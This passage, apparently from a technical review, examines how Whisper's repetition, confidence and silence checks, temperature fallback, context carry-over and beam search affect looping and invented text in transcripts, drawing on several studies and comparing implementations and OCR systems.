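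For a time, the silence rule also let loops through. The problem began with OpenAI's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* (change 1279 to Whisper's code), which was meant to save computing time. The no-speech probability doesn't depend on sampling, so it is the same at every temperature, and retrying a window that already counts as silent is wasteful. But the new code cancelled the retry whenever the no-speech probability was above 0.6, without checking the average log-probability.

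Suppose a window has a no-speech probability of 0.7, and the model fills it with a loop that has a compression ratio of 8 and an average log-probability of −0.1. The compression check triggers a retry, but the faulty rule cancels it because the window is supposedly silent. The program later drops the text only if its average log-probability is also low. Since −0.1 is high, the program keeps the loop. By default, Whisper then gives the model this text as context for the next window, which can restart the loop there.

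OpenAI's *Bugfix*, change 1903, corrected this. A window now counts as silent only if it failed because of its log-probability, so the loop in the example would trigger a retry. Mintlify, a documentation site, lists the correction under Whisper's release 20250625, and piwheels' *openai-whisper* page dates that release to 26 June 2025. Releases made between the two changes had the faulty rule, so it has probably affected some published figures on Whisper's loops, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

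### The same checks in other software

Many people run Whisper through other programs, which measure repetition differently.

| | OpenAI's code | Hugging Face Transformers | whisper.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of repetition | Compression ratio of the text | Compression ratio of the token numbers | Entropy of the last 32 tokens |
| Output fails if | Ratio is above 2.4 | Ratio is above the user's limit, commonly 1.35 | Entropy is below 2.4 and the output has more than 32 tokens |
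| Limit on average log-probability | −1 | The user's choice, commonly −1 | −1 |
| Checks on by default | Yes | No | Yes |

The Transformers library (Hugging Face, 2024) compresses the token IDs, at two bytes each, so a long single-token word counts for no more than a comma. The resulting ratios are on a different scale from OpenAI's. OpenAI's limit of 2.4 would be a much looser check in Transformers, and the Transformers limit of 1.35 would probably reject a lot of ordinary speech in OpenAI's code. The Transformers checks do nothing unless the user sets the limits and supplies a list of temperatures to try. The library's silence rule requires both a high no-speech probability and a low log-probability, so it does not have the fault that OpenAI had to correct.

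The program whisper.cpp, a version of Whisper for personal computers, doesn't use compression at all. It counts how often each token occurs among the last 32 and computes the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v f_v \ln f_v$$

where $f_v$ is the share of the 32 places that token $v$ takes up. Varied text has high entropy and repetitive text has low entropy, so 2.4 is a minimum here, whereas it is a maximum in OpenAI's code.

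If a loop consists of $k$ different tokens that occur equally often, its entropy is $\ln k$. "Thank you." is about three tokens long, which gives 1.10, far below the limit. Eleven different tokens give 2.398 and just fail, but twelve give 2.485 and pass. A loop can therefore pass, however many times it repeats, if the repeated phrase contains enough different tokens. Short loops can also go undetected in whisper.cpp, which doesn't test five copies of "Thank you." because they total only about 15 tokens. The same text fails in OpenAI's code.

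"Whisper with fallback" can therefore mean different things in different studies. A study that ran the model through Transformers with the default settings did not use these checks.

### How well the signals find invented text

The thresholds are meant to trigger retries, but users could also treat them as a warning that a transcript is unreliable. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested this on Whisper large-v3 by training a simple classifier (a logistic regression) to predict from the three signals whether a transcript contained a hallucination.

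They scored the classifier by F1, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged transcripts that contain a hallucination, and *recall*, the share of hallucinated transcripts that it flags.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The classifier reached an F1 of 23.6%. Jasiński and colleagues conclude that the signals cannot separate hallucinations from the general effects of poor audio.

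The transcripts came from a dataset that Barański, Jasiński and colleagues built from recordings of company earnings calls (*HALAS*, 2026). They ran seven speech recognition models on about 57,000 short segments and selected the segments on which the models' transcripts disagreed most as candidates. Two annotators listened to each candidate and marked any words with no phonetic connection to the audio, and a third settled disagreements. The final dataset has 3,611 clips, mostly under ten seconds long.

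Whisper large-v3 hallucinated in 23.8% of these clips and looped in 0.5% (18 clips). The selection deliberately favoured difficult audio, so these rates do not represent ordinary use. Barański and colleagues also removed repeated phrases before measuring disagreement, to keep loops from dominating the selection, which makes the loop rate even less representative.

An F1 of 23.6% is lower than flagging every clip would have scored. That strategy scores 38% when 23.8% of clips contain a hallucination, and 26% when 15% do. The paper's other results imply a rate of roughly 15% for the test clips.

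The signals may still be useful despite this result, because F1 depends on the classifier's threshold, and a classifier that flags very few clips scores badly even if it ranks them well. In a related test, Jasiński and colleagues report that a logistic regression on other features of the text flagged few clips and found only 15.5% of the hallucinations. They do not report how well the three signals rank the clips.

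The data also put the signals at a disadvantage. The annotators excluded clips without speech, which the no-speech probability is supposed to identify. Barański and colleagues ran large-v3 with OpenAI's code at its default settings, so fallback was active. Whisper had already retried many of the outputs with bad scores, and most of the remaining hallucinations had passed the checks. The study had no comparison run without fallback, so the results don't show how many hallucinations the checks removed, how many the retries introduced, or whether loops were rare because of fallback or because large-v3 seldom loops on short clips.

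The test does show that the three numbers are poor indicators of whether a transcript that Whisper has already accepted is faithful. This is largely because the most common hallucinations across the seven models were phrases such as "you", "thank you" and "okay", which are too short to be repetitive and too ordinary to look improbable. In large-v3's output, the ten most common hallucinated phrases accounted for 59% of the total. However, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, rated more than a quarter of large-v3's hallucinations as severe, meaning that they contradicted or altered the meaning.

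Other measures that use only the text did little better. Jasiński and colleagues scored several of them by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a measure ranks a random hallucinated transcript above a random clean one. The share of repeated five-word sequences scored 50.3% on these clips, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. A search for phrases that Whisper often invents scored 53.8%, presumably because people on earnings calls actually say some of them, such as "thank you". The best single measure was the number of characters per second of audio, at 68.2%.

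The decoder's internal states provided better evidence than the three signals. Jasiński and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a *probe*, on these states across each whole transcript. It reached an F1 of 65.5% in cross-validation, where each part of the training data takes a turn as the test set, and 62.1% on the separate test clips. The probe doesn't need a correct transcript when it runs, so it could in principle replace the thresholds. However, training it requires human-labelled examples, and the three signals are far simpler to compute.

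Even at this level, about a third of the hallucinations in the test clips went undetected. The hallucinations that the probe and two other kinds of detector all missed were almost always single function words, such as "was" or "the", which nobody could identify as invented without listening to the recording.

### Speakers who repeat themselves

The opposite mistake is to reject a correct transcript because the speaker repeated something. This is an obvious concern for people who stutter. Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, tested Whisper on 2,621 three-second podcast clips, 2,079 with a stutter and 542 fluent.

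| Clips with hallucinations | Large-v2 | Large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent speech | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Stuttered speech | 14% | 2.9% |
| Speech with repeated sounds | 22.6% | 6.9% |

The gap between fluent and stuttered speech is large for both models, but the study does not show whether the thresholds contributed to it, because Sridhar and Wu do not state whether fallback was active. It probably was for large-v2, which they ran through OpenAI's service. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in the forum post *Inconsistencies in the Temperature parameter in Transcriptions endpoint*, the service uses log-probability to adjust the temperature automatically when the setting is 0, the default.

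The large-v3 tests used Hugging Face, where the checks are off unless the user turns them on. In one clip, a speaker stuttered on "all to" and large-v3 wrote "oh" well over a hundred times. That output would fail any of the repetition checks, which suggests they were off, although the same output could result if every retry also failed. Because the software differed between the two models, the improvement from large-v2 to large-v3 may not be entirely due to the model.

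Stuttering is unlikely to cause false alarms in clips this short. For example, large-v2 correctly transcribed one clip as "So, j-j-j-j-j-just", which has a compression ratio of exactly 1. False alarms are more likely in longer recordings, where a speaker has time to repeat a whole phrase, or with chants, song choruses and repeated instructions.

The compression-ratio check can also miss errors in short clips. When one speaker stuttered on "earth", large-v3 wrote "oink" six times. Sridhar and Wu class this as a degrading hallucination, a kind they had not seen described for other speech. The output's compression ratio is 1.81, so it would pass under OpenAI's default limit.

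Large-v3 sometimes made the opposite error and removed real repetition. It transcribed a stuttered "so just" as fluent speech, and changed "which is which is terrible which is" to "which is terrible which is terrible". Sridhar and Wu see this as a loss for people who want a transcript to represent how they speak.

Researchers could measure false alarms properly by running the same software on the repetitive clips from *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, once with the checks on and once with them off.

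## Retrying at higher temperatures

When a window fails the compression or confidence check, Whisper discards the text and decodes the same audio again with more randomness. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, introduced this procedure together with the model. It runs as follows:

1. Decode the window at temperature 0, using beam search with five beams.
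2. If the text passes both checks, accept it and go to the next window.
3. If the text is improbable and the no-speech probability is high, treat the window as silent and drop the text.
4. Otherwise, raise the temperature by 0.2, decode the window again by sampling, and return to step 2.
5. Stop after the attempt at temperature 1.0, whether or not it passed.

The early retries are barely random. A temperature of 0.2 raises every probability to the fifth power before rescaling, so a token that was already likely becomes almost certain. This would happen, for example, to a loop's next token if it always had probability 0.90 and a single alternative had 0.10.

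| Temperature of the retry | Probability of the looping token | Chance of leaving the loop within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99998 | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.996 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 0.975 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 0.940 | 96% |
| 1.0 | 0.900 | 99.5% |

A retry decodes the window again from the beginning, so it can also produce different text before the point where the loop began. Even so, breaking a persistent loop will usually take one of the last three attempts.

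Retries in Whisper's command-line program escape loops less often than the table suggests. Each retry draws five samples and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability, which is usually very high for looping text. If each sample has a 30% chance of looping and a loop always outscores the other samples, the retry will return a loop 83% of the time. Whisper's Python interface draws only one sample by default, so the chance of a loop there is 30%.

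Retrying can lead to the correct result for a silent window, which is no text. The silence rule in step 3 does not remove a confident loop, but if the next attempt produces rambling text with an average log-probability of −1.3, Whisper drops it. A confident "Thank you." would still stay in the transcript.

### When every attempt fails

Some windows fail at all six temperatures. OpenAI's code then returns the last attempt, made at temperature 1.0. The program faster-whisper, a popular reimplementation that runs the same models more quickly, instead takes the attempts that passed the compression check and returns the one with the highest average log-probability. If none passed, it chooses from all six by the same measure.

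Here is an invented example in which a loop gives way to improbable text:

| Temperature | Compression ratio | Average log-probability | Reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | −0.10 | Repetitive |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | −0.12 | Repetitive |
| 0.4 | 3.1 | −0.45 | Repetitive |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | −1.15 | Improbable |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | −1.40 | Improbable |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | −1.90 | Improbable |

OpenAI's code returns the text from temperature 1.0, which has the lowest model probability of the six. faster-whisper returns the text from 0.6, which narrowly missed the limit. faster-whisper's choice seems better here, although no published test appears to compare the two rules. A drawback of its rule is that when all six attempts loop, it tends to pick the most probable loop.

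A third option is to keep the original output. *CAST* (Mishra, Bolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that captions television programmes at Warner Bros. Discovery. It runs Whisper large-v3 at temperature 0 and retries only when it detects repetition, such as a phrase that occurs at least six times in a row. The retry uses Whisper's usual temperatures from 0 to 1. If the loop persists, the system splits the audio near where the loop began and decodes the halves separately, trying different cuts until both halves are clean. If no cut works, it keeps the looping transcript so that a failed repair never deletes words. This also leaves the failure visible to caption reviewers.

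On 100 programmes totalling about 60 hours, the detector flagged 55 of 9,001 segments. Retrying the whole segment produced text without a detectable loop for 37 of them (about two-thirds), and the other 18 went on to the splitting stage. Mishra and colleagues do not report how many of the 37 new transcripts were correct. The full system had a lower WER than a standard Whisper pipeline (5.36% versus 6.99%), but it also changed how the audio was cleaned, divided and routed, so the retries' effect on WER is unknown.

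Other software may not retry at all. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* points out that vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, offers none of Whisper's three thresholds.

### How an invention reaches later windows

Whisper passes text from one window to the next, which can carry invented words forward as well as restart a repetition loop. Radford and colleagues trained the model to use this context, hoping it would help resolve unclear speech.

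To limit this risk, the code clears the context whenever it accepts a window's text at a temperature above 0.5, so the next window starts without any earlier text. Text accepted at 0, 0.2 or 0.4 stays in the context. The assumption seems to be that text from a high-temperature retry is too unreliable to use as context, although it still goes into the transcript.

The rule does not protect against invented text that passes on the first attempt. Suppose a recording of a meeting contains 30 seconds of rustling paper, and Whisper writes "We will close the Leeds office in March" with an average log-probability of −0.5. The text passes at temperature 0 and becomes context for the next window. If someone then mumbles, the false sentence makes words about Leeds, offices and closures more probable. This raises the average log-probability of a transcript that contains them, so it is more likely to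 pass too. A reader would then find two passages that seem to confirm each other.

The context holds up to 223 tokens, or roughly the last minute of ordinary speech, so new text will eventually push the false sentence out. Silence can delay this, because a window that Whisper drops as silent adds nothing to the context. The sentence about Leeds would still be there after ten minutes of silence.

Retries can also affect later windows through timing. Whisper writes timestamps along with the words and often uses the last one to set the start of the next window. A retry that ends with a different timestamp therefore changes the audio in the next window, and possibly in every later window. This helps explain why two runs on the same long recording can differ well beyond the passage where sampling took place. A wrong timestamp can also make Whisper skip speech or transcribe it twice.

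### The ablation in the Whisper paper

Radford and colleagues tested their rules for long recordings by adding them one at a time and measuring the WER on seven datasets. These include TED talks (TED-LIUM3), company earnings calls, and interviews with speakers of African American English (CORAAL).

| Dataset (WER, %) | Greedy only | + Beam search | + Temperature fallback | + Silence rule | + Earlier text as context | + Limit on the first timestamp |
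|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED-LIUM3 | 3.95 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 3.56 | 3.42 | 3.51 |
| Meanwhile | 5.16 | 5.71 | 5.71 | 4.61 | 6.16 | 5.26 |
| Kincaid46 | 9.69 | 9.42 | 9.42 | 9.45 | 8.72 | 8.41 |
| Rev16 | 11.7 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Earnings-21 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 9.63 | 9.73 |
| Earnings-22 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| CORAAL | 22.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 18.1 | 19.1 |
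| Average | 11.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Beam search lowered the average WER from 11.0% to 10.6%. Adding temperature fallback left the reported WER unchanged on all seven datasets. This is surprising, because each retry replaces a text with a random sample. Perhaps very few windows failed, or the gains and losses cancelled out. A copying error is also possible, since the paper states that each rule reduces the WER overall, which contradicts the fallback figures.

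Rounding can hide some changes. Earnings-22 has 119 hours of audio, or about a million words at an ordinary speaking rate. Two results that both round to 13.4% can differ by almost 0.1 percentage points, or about a thousand errors. Rounding hides much smaller differences in the datasets with results reported to two decimal places.

In the next column, where Whisper could also drop text under the silence rule, the WER fell on six of the seven datasets. Dropping text can lower the WER only by removing wrong words, so after all the retries the transcripts must still have contained unsupported text in windows that looked silent.

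The order in which the rules were added also matters. Radford and colleagues added fallback before they let Whisper use earlier text as context, so when they tested fallback, a loop in one window could not spread to the next. Loops can spread under the default settings, and retries might be worth much more there. They report no test of the complete system without fallback, so the paper doesn't show whether this is true. They acknowledge that loops and "complete hallucination" remained with all the rules in place.

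### How WER hides an exchange of failures

WER can stay the same even when the content of the transcripts changes a lot. Suppose a speaker says 60 words and the last 15 are hard to hear. At temperature 0, Whisper gets the first 45 right and fills the rest with a 15-word repetition loop. A retry at a higher temperature gets the same 45 right but ends with 15 words of fluent, made-up text. Both transcripts have 15 substitutions and a WER of 25%, but only the loop would alert a reader to the error.

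A longer loop would score worse, as with the sentence about Boyd, so the retry would appear to have removed errors even though it had recovered no words.

Errors in rare windows also have little effect on an average. In the test by Mishra and colleagues, segments averaged about 63 words, so the 37 segments that stopped looping after a retry held about 0.4% of all the words. If the retries had produced only invented words in those segments, the overall WER would have been only about 0.4 percentage points higher than if they had transcribed every word correctly.

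In Ginjala and colleagues' test on damaged audio, Whisper large-v3 inserted nearly eight times as many words as Qwen3-ASR, though their WERs were within three points of each other. Koenecke and colleagues point out that errors that add equally to the WER can also differ in harm. A reader can easily work out that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but an invented quotation can permanently change the reader's impression of the speaker.

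### Tests with retries switched off

*Whisper-LM* (de Zuazo, Navas and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic comparison of decoding with and without retries at higher temperatures, using short clips. It tested seven sizes of Whisper on twelve sets of recorded sentences in Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish, decoding everything once at temperature 0 only and once with the full range of temperatures. The difference in WER was close to zero for every model size, and a statistical test found no consistent effect (p = 0.59). By comparison, turning off beam search raised WER by 3% to 17% in relative terms.

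This result justifies leaving retries off for short, clear sentences, the decision de Zuazo and colleagues had to make. As they acknowledge, it can't be extended to long recordings, where loops have more time to develop and can pass from window to window. They also measured only WER, which would stay the same if retries replaced loops with invented text that added as many errors.

When the GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, used Whisper to transcribe a long broadcast, the transcripts changed substantially from run to run. Whisper's creators had explained that this happens when an output fails the checks and sampling begins, and had warned that text from the highest temperatures is "also less likely to be correct". They suggested switching the retries off.

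GDELT ran four sizes of Whisper without retries, using each to transcribe and translate a broadcast twice. Each model now produced the same output both times, but repeated text replaced more than half the broadcast. GDELT's earlier runs with retries also had gaps, repetition and hallucinations. It doesn't report how much of the missing speech those runs had recovered, or how much they had replaced with invented text.

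The damage probably spread so far because Whisper clears the context only after it accepts text at a temperature above 0.5, and without retries no window ever reaches that temperature. The test therefore removed both the retries and the clearing of context. If GDELT left the other settings at their defaults, each loop became context for the next window and encouraged another loop there. Someone who wants repeatable output could turn off both the retries and the use of earlier text. According to OpenAI's code comments, turning off earlier text makes the model less prone to getting stuck, but the output is less consistent between windows.

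When the temperature is set to 0, OpenAI's paid service is supposed to raise it automatically "until certain thresholds are hit", so a developer who chooses 0 to avoid randomness may get sampling instead. The documentation quoted in the forum post *Inconsistencies in the Temperature parameter in Transcriptions endpoint* mentions log-probability but not the compression ratio, which is the better check for loops.

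The post reports that the service didn't match this description. With the temperature explicitly set to 0, the service always transcribed a 34-second French recording of a customer service call as "Je vous en prie" ("you're welcome"), repeated over and over. When the setting was left out, which should have made no difference, the service returned a conversation about a faulty telephone line. That text varied between attempts, as it would if the service had retried by sampling.

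The user calls the second transcript correct, and it is clearly more useful than the loop. But it opens with "pour sewer" and contains "sontarbent", which isn't French. It also gives a customer number, 23 0 0 8 1. Readers who notice the nonsense words will know to be careful, but they couldn't tell from the transcript if a digit in that number were wrong.

Users of faster-whisper ran a similar comparison by accident when a bug made the program crash on Windows. Setting the temperature to 0 avoided the crash, but one user complains in the bug report, *Windows process crashes when the GPU model is unloaded*, that this caused looping. Another had noticed that recordings of coughing could cause extensive hallucinations at temperatures above 0. These are anecdotes about different recordings, but they fit the idea that retries help when there is speech to recover and do harm when there isn't.

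### Invented sentences in Whisper's ordinary output

The best-known figures on the output of OpenAI's service at its standard settings come from a study by Koenecke and colleagues, who sent it 13,140 short recordings in April and May 2023. The speakers described pictures, retold fairy tales and talked about their lives. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were controls.

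Koenecke and colleagues looked for recordings where two runs produced clearly different text and where Whisper had written more than the speaker said. They checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or a stereotype appeared in 19%; a false name, relationship or state of health in 13%; and a false claim to authority, such as a link to a website, in 8%.

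One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both runs began with the mishearing "Take the bread and add butter". The first then added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the second added one to dip two or three sticks in egg wash.

Sampling at a moderate temperature would produce this pattern. Where the audio strongly supports one word, that word has nearly all the probability and each run produces it. Once the speech ends, many continuations are about equally likely, and the runs diverge. The variation puzzled Koenecke and colleagues because the temperature was at its default of 0, and they suggested that Whisper relies too heavily on language modelling. Automatic retries are a simpler explanation for the variation, though not for the invented text.

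If that explanation is right, the search was more likely to find inventions that came from retries. Decoding at temperature 0 normally gives almost the same result every time, so an invention from the first attempt would tend to appear in both runs and the search would miss it. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercounted inventions for this reason.

The study did not isolate the effect of fallback. It did not record the temperature that produced each transcript, compare runs with and without retries, or save the failed attempts. In some of the 187 recordings, a retry may have replaced a repetition loop with invented text. In others, the first attempt may already have contained invented text, or may have been correct but rejected for its low average log-probability. The service could also have changed between the two runs.

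Whisper can invent text without any retries. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* used greedy decoding without fallback, and large-v3 still wrote words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. Fallback might not have removed many of these, since short phrases decoded with high confidence pass its checks.

In the data from Koenecke and colleagues, Whisper was somewhat more likely to invent text when recordings had long pauses. It did so in 1.7% of recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. On average, 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In a statistical model that accounted for age, education and other factors, going from no silence to complete silence multiplied the odds of an invention by about 2.6. Pauses are only part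 of the explanation, because ten more words also multiplied the odds by about 1.75.

By December 2023, the service still produced invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Luck can't explain the drop, because about 83% of individual runs on the 187 recordings had contained invented text in the spring. Koenecke and colleagues credit updates to Whisper in late November, but the test can't show whether a change to the retries contributed. OpenAI has since added newer transcription models to the service. According to its *Speech to text* guide, these models support fewer settings.

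### Retries when reading documents

Programs that turn page images into text have adopted nearly the same remedy. One is olmOCR, from the Allen Institute for AI, which uses a model that generates text from images. The paper *olmOCR* (2025) reports that the most common failure was endless repetition of a token, line or paragraph, and that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.8 made this less likely. The program retries a failed page up to a set number of times. If the page still fails, the program extracts the text already stored in the PDF file.

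Whisper has no equivalent of that last step. Stored text may be badly ordered or full of gaps, but it comes from the document, and no language model has filled the gaps with plausible sentences. This fallback is weakest on scanned pages, which may have no stored text or only the output of an older recogniser.

The first version of olmOCR used a temperature of 0.8 from the first attempt. *olmOCR 2* (2025) explains that lower temperatures tended to give better results but risked loops. The program now starts at 0.1 and raises the temperature by 0.1 with each retry, up to 0.8. With this change, it scored 72.8 (± 1.2) on the developers' benchmark. The score can't be credited to retrying alone, because the change also lowered the temperature for pages that succeed on the first attempt. Those pages are probably the large majority, so they could account for most of any benefit.

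Other changes to olmOCR reduced the need for retries. The first model had to write its output in JSON, and the developers saw more loops with it. Switching to YAML, which uses less punctuation, cut the retry rate sharply. A bug had also kept all blank pages out of the training data, and the model invented text when given one, much as Whisper does with silence. The developers fixed this in training.

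*Mobilizing the Archive* (2026) comes closer to a direct test of retries. It used another document reader, dots.ocr, to collect translated texts in languages with few digital resources. The reader normally ran at temperature 0.1 and sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Whenever that happened, it was rerun at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The retries substantially improved recognition of Korean, traditional Chinese and Hebrew script.

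Here both versions began at the same temperature, so the improvement does come from retrying. It is less clear how much of the improvement is more accurate text and how much is just shorter output. Results were measured by character error rate, which is calculated like the WER but with characters in place of words, and long loops raise it sharply. Suppose a page has 1,000 characters, and the reader gets 200 right and then loops until it has written 10,000. The error rate is then at least 900%, because there are 9,000 extra characters. Any retry that returns about 1,000 characters will score around 100% or less, even if every sentence is made up. Some of the pages were probably recovered properly, but we can't tell how many from the error rate.

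*Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), a study of training methods for a Thai document reader, shows how to measure recovery more directly. Ordinary training on examples raised the average number of loops on a benchmark from 3.0 to 10.3, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 2.3. The developers also counted a page as failed if its text was very far from the correct version, whether or not the output looped. About 14 pages recovered after reinforcement learning, and they accounted for 84% of the improvement in text accuracy.

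The second criterion was useful on a photographed textbook page. Before reinforcement learning, the model returned only the page number without looping, so counting loops would have missed the problem. The same two-part test would work for retries, with invented text counted separately.

### The missing comparisons

For long recordings, no published study seems to have run Whisper with its default settings, switched off only the retries, and had people check the results against the audio. Such a test should also separate retries from the use of earlier text, because turning off the retries stops Whisper from clearing the context. That would take four runs on the same recordings:

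| | Earlier text as context | No earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Retries on | Whisper's default | Retries alone |
| Retries off | Loops can spread freely | Neither |

Listeners would count loops, invented words and missing words separately in each run. The recordings would need to include pauses, music and noise as well as clear speech, since retries probably affect each differently. A fifth run could leave failed windows blank to show whether retries restore enough real speech to justify the text they invent.

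OpenAI's Whisper code records the temperature at which it accepted each segment, so a smaller study could check whether segments accepted at higher temperatures contain more invented text. They probably do, but difficult audio is also more likely to need a retry, so a simple comparison would make retries look worse than they are. To avoid this problem, researchers could save the failed attempts and have a listener compare each window's rejected text with its replacement. The listener would mark whether the retry recovered the speaker's words, lost words that the first attempt had right, or replaced a repetition loop with invented text.

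Document readers need the same test on the pages that fail. It should keep the starting temperature fixed and score those pages separately, so that thousands of easy pages don't hide the result.

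## Searching over several candidates

Temperature fallback replaces an output after it fails a check. Beam search, which Whisper uses for its first attempt at each window, compares several candidates during decoding to try to avoid a retry.

### How beam search works

The *width* is the number of partial outputs that the search keeps at each step. A width of 1 is greedy decoding. Suppose a speaker says "Ice cream melts", and a recogniser searches with a width of 2. The numbers below are invented. Each is the probability of the whole text so far, which is the product of its token probabilities.

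| Step | Best candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I" 0.55, "Ice" 0.40 | Both |
| 2 | "Ice cream" 0.36, "I scream" 0.28, "I seem" 0.11 | "Ice cream", "I scream" |
| 3 | "Ice cream melts" 0.29, "I scream most" 0.08, "I scream much" 0.06 | "Ice cream melts", "I scream most" |
| 4 | "Ice cream melts" and end 0.26, "I scream most" and end 0.06 | The search returns "Ice cream melts" |

Greedy decoding would choose "I" at the first step and could not revise that choice. A search with two beams also keeps "Ice", even though it is less probable at first. The next word, "cream", follows "Ice" with a probability of 0.9, while "scream" follows "I" with a probability of only 0.5, so the better transcript, "Ice cream", ranks first after the second step.

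In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying. Every token has a probability below 1, so every logarithm is negative and each extra token lowers the total. This favours short outputs. The usual correction is *length normalisation*, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives as

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|^{\alpha}} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \ln p_i$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ is usually between 0.6 and 1, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Suppose a three-token candidate has a total of −1.5 and a six-token candidate has −2.4. Without normalisation the short one wins. With $\alpha = 1$ the scores are −0.50 and −0.40, so the long one wins, but with $\alpha = 0.6$ they are −0.78 and −0.82 and the short one wins again. The choice of exponent can therefore decide whether part of a sentence goes missing.

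### Why a stock phrase can win

An improbable first word can also lead to a phrase that nobody said. Suppose someone mumbles a sentence, and the most probable first words are "We" (0.30), "I" (0.12), "They" (0.08), "Thank" (0.05) and "So" (0.04). The audio is so unclear that each later word of the real sentence has a probability of only 0.3. After "Thank", however, the model assigns 0.98 to "you" and 0.95 each to the full stop and the end marker.

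Greedy decoding starts with "We" and writes a guess at the sentence. If the guess is ten tokens long, including the end marker, its total probability is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. "Thank you." has a probability of 0.044, over 7,000 times as much. A search of width three drops "Thank" at the first step, but a search of width five keeps it and returns "Thank you." Length normalisation doesn't help, because "Thank you." also has the better average log-probability, −0.78 compared with −1.20.

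The guess at −1.20 would also fail Whisper's confidence check, while "Thank you." would pass. A wider search looks for high-probability text, and the checks then use high probability as a sign that the text is reliable.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfectly trained model can prefer a bad output in this way. Suppose an input has $N$ good outputs, all equally likely, and that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contains one of $M$ bad outputs instead. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/M$. A bad output is therefore the most probable one when

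$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} > \frac{M}{N}$$

Suppose a short sentence has 20 equally likely good translations and 10 equally likely bad outputs. Each bad output is more likely than any single good translation only if the error rate in the training data is above one in three. A scientific abstract might have $2^{100}$ acceptable versions, and then an error rate of $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$ is enough. Sampling from the same model would almost never produce a bad output at that rate, since bad outputs would appear only as often as they did in training.

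Whisper is more likely to output a stock video-caption phrase, such as "Thanks for watching", when speech is unclear. Clear speech has very few acceptable transcripts, so the best one is more probable than a stock phrase. Unclear speech spreads the probability over many possible sentences, so a stock phrase with a single wording can score higher than any of them.

### Beam width and invented phrases in Whisper

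Barański and colleagues tested different beam widths on recordings that combined speech with other sounds. They began with 80 recordings, about ten seconds long on average, that Whisper large-v3 transcribed correctly. They added 1, 10, 20 or 30 seconds of non-speech sound before the speech, after it, or both. In half the test conditions, the noise also continued under the speech. The full set had 416,000 files. They kept the temperature at 0, so Whisper could not retry.

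Barański and colleagues report loops and common invented phrases as shares of the hallucinations they detected. The table converts these to shares of all files, for the condition where noise and speech did not overlap.

| Beam width | Files with a detected hallucination | Files with a loop | Files with a common invented phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 15.2% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 28.0% | 17.1% | 13.1% |
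| 5 | 28.2% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

About 0.6% of files contain both a loop and a listed phrase at width 1, and about 1.8% do at width 5. Files with a listed phrase and no loop rose from 4.3% to 13.0%, which accounts for the whole increase in detected hallucinations. The wider search therefore added stock phrases and left the number of loops about the same.

With overlapping noise, the detected rate went from 20.3% to 28.3% and then to 37.4%. The last figure is out of line with the others and unexplained in the paper, and it may be a misprint for 27.4%. The pattern is already clear at width 3, where listed phrases appeared in 12.5% of files, up from 4.9% at width 1.

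The detector recognises only loops and phrases on a fixed list. Barański and colleagues compiled the list from text that Whisper had produced more than four times on non-speech audio, and removed phrases that are common in ordinary English. "Thank you", Whisper's most frequent invention, is therefore not on the list, so the true number of stock phrases may be higher. The detector would also miss an original invented sentence. If greedy decoding produced many of those and the wider search replaced them with listed phrases, the total number of inventions rose by less than the table suggests, or possibly not at all. Settling this would require people to listen to the audio, which the experiment did not include.

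Other results from the same paper support the idea that the model produces stock phrases when it lacks evidence. With greedy decoding, added silence led to listed phrases in about 11.5% of files and loops in 5.8%, while added sounds led to listed phrases in 4.6% and loops in 16.9%. Silence contains nothing to transcribe, but a dog's bark suggests "woof", which the model can then repeat. The length of the non-speech audio mattered even more. Hallucinations were detected in 0.3% of files with one-second sounds and 44.5% of files with thirty-second sounds.

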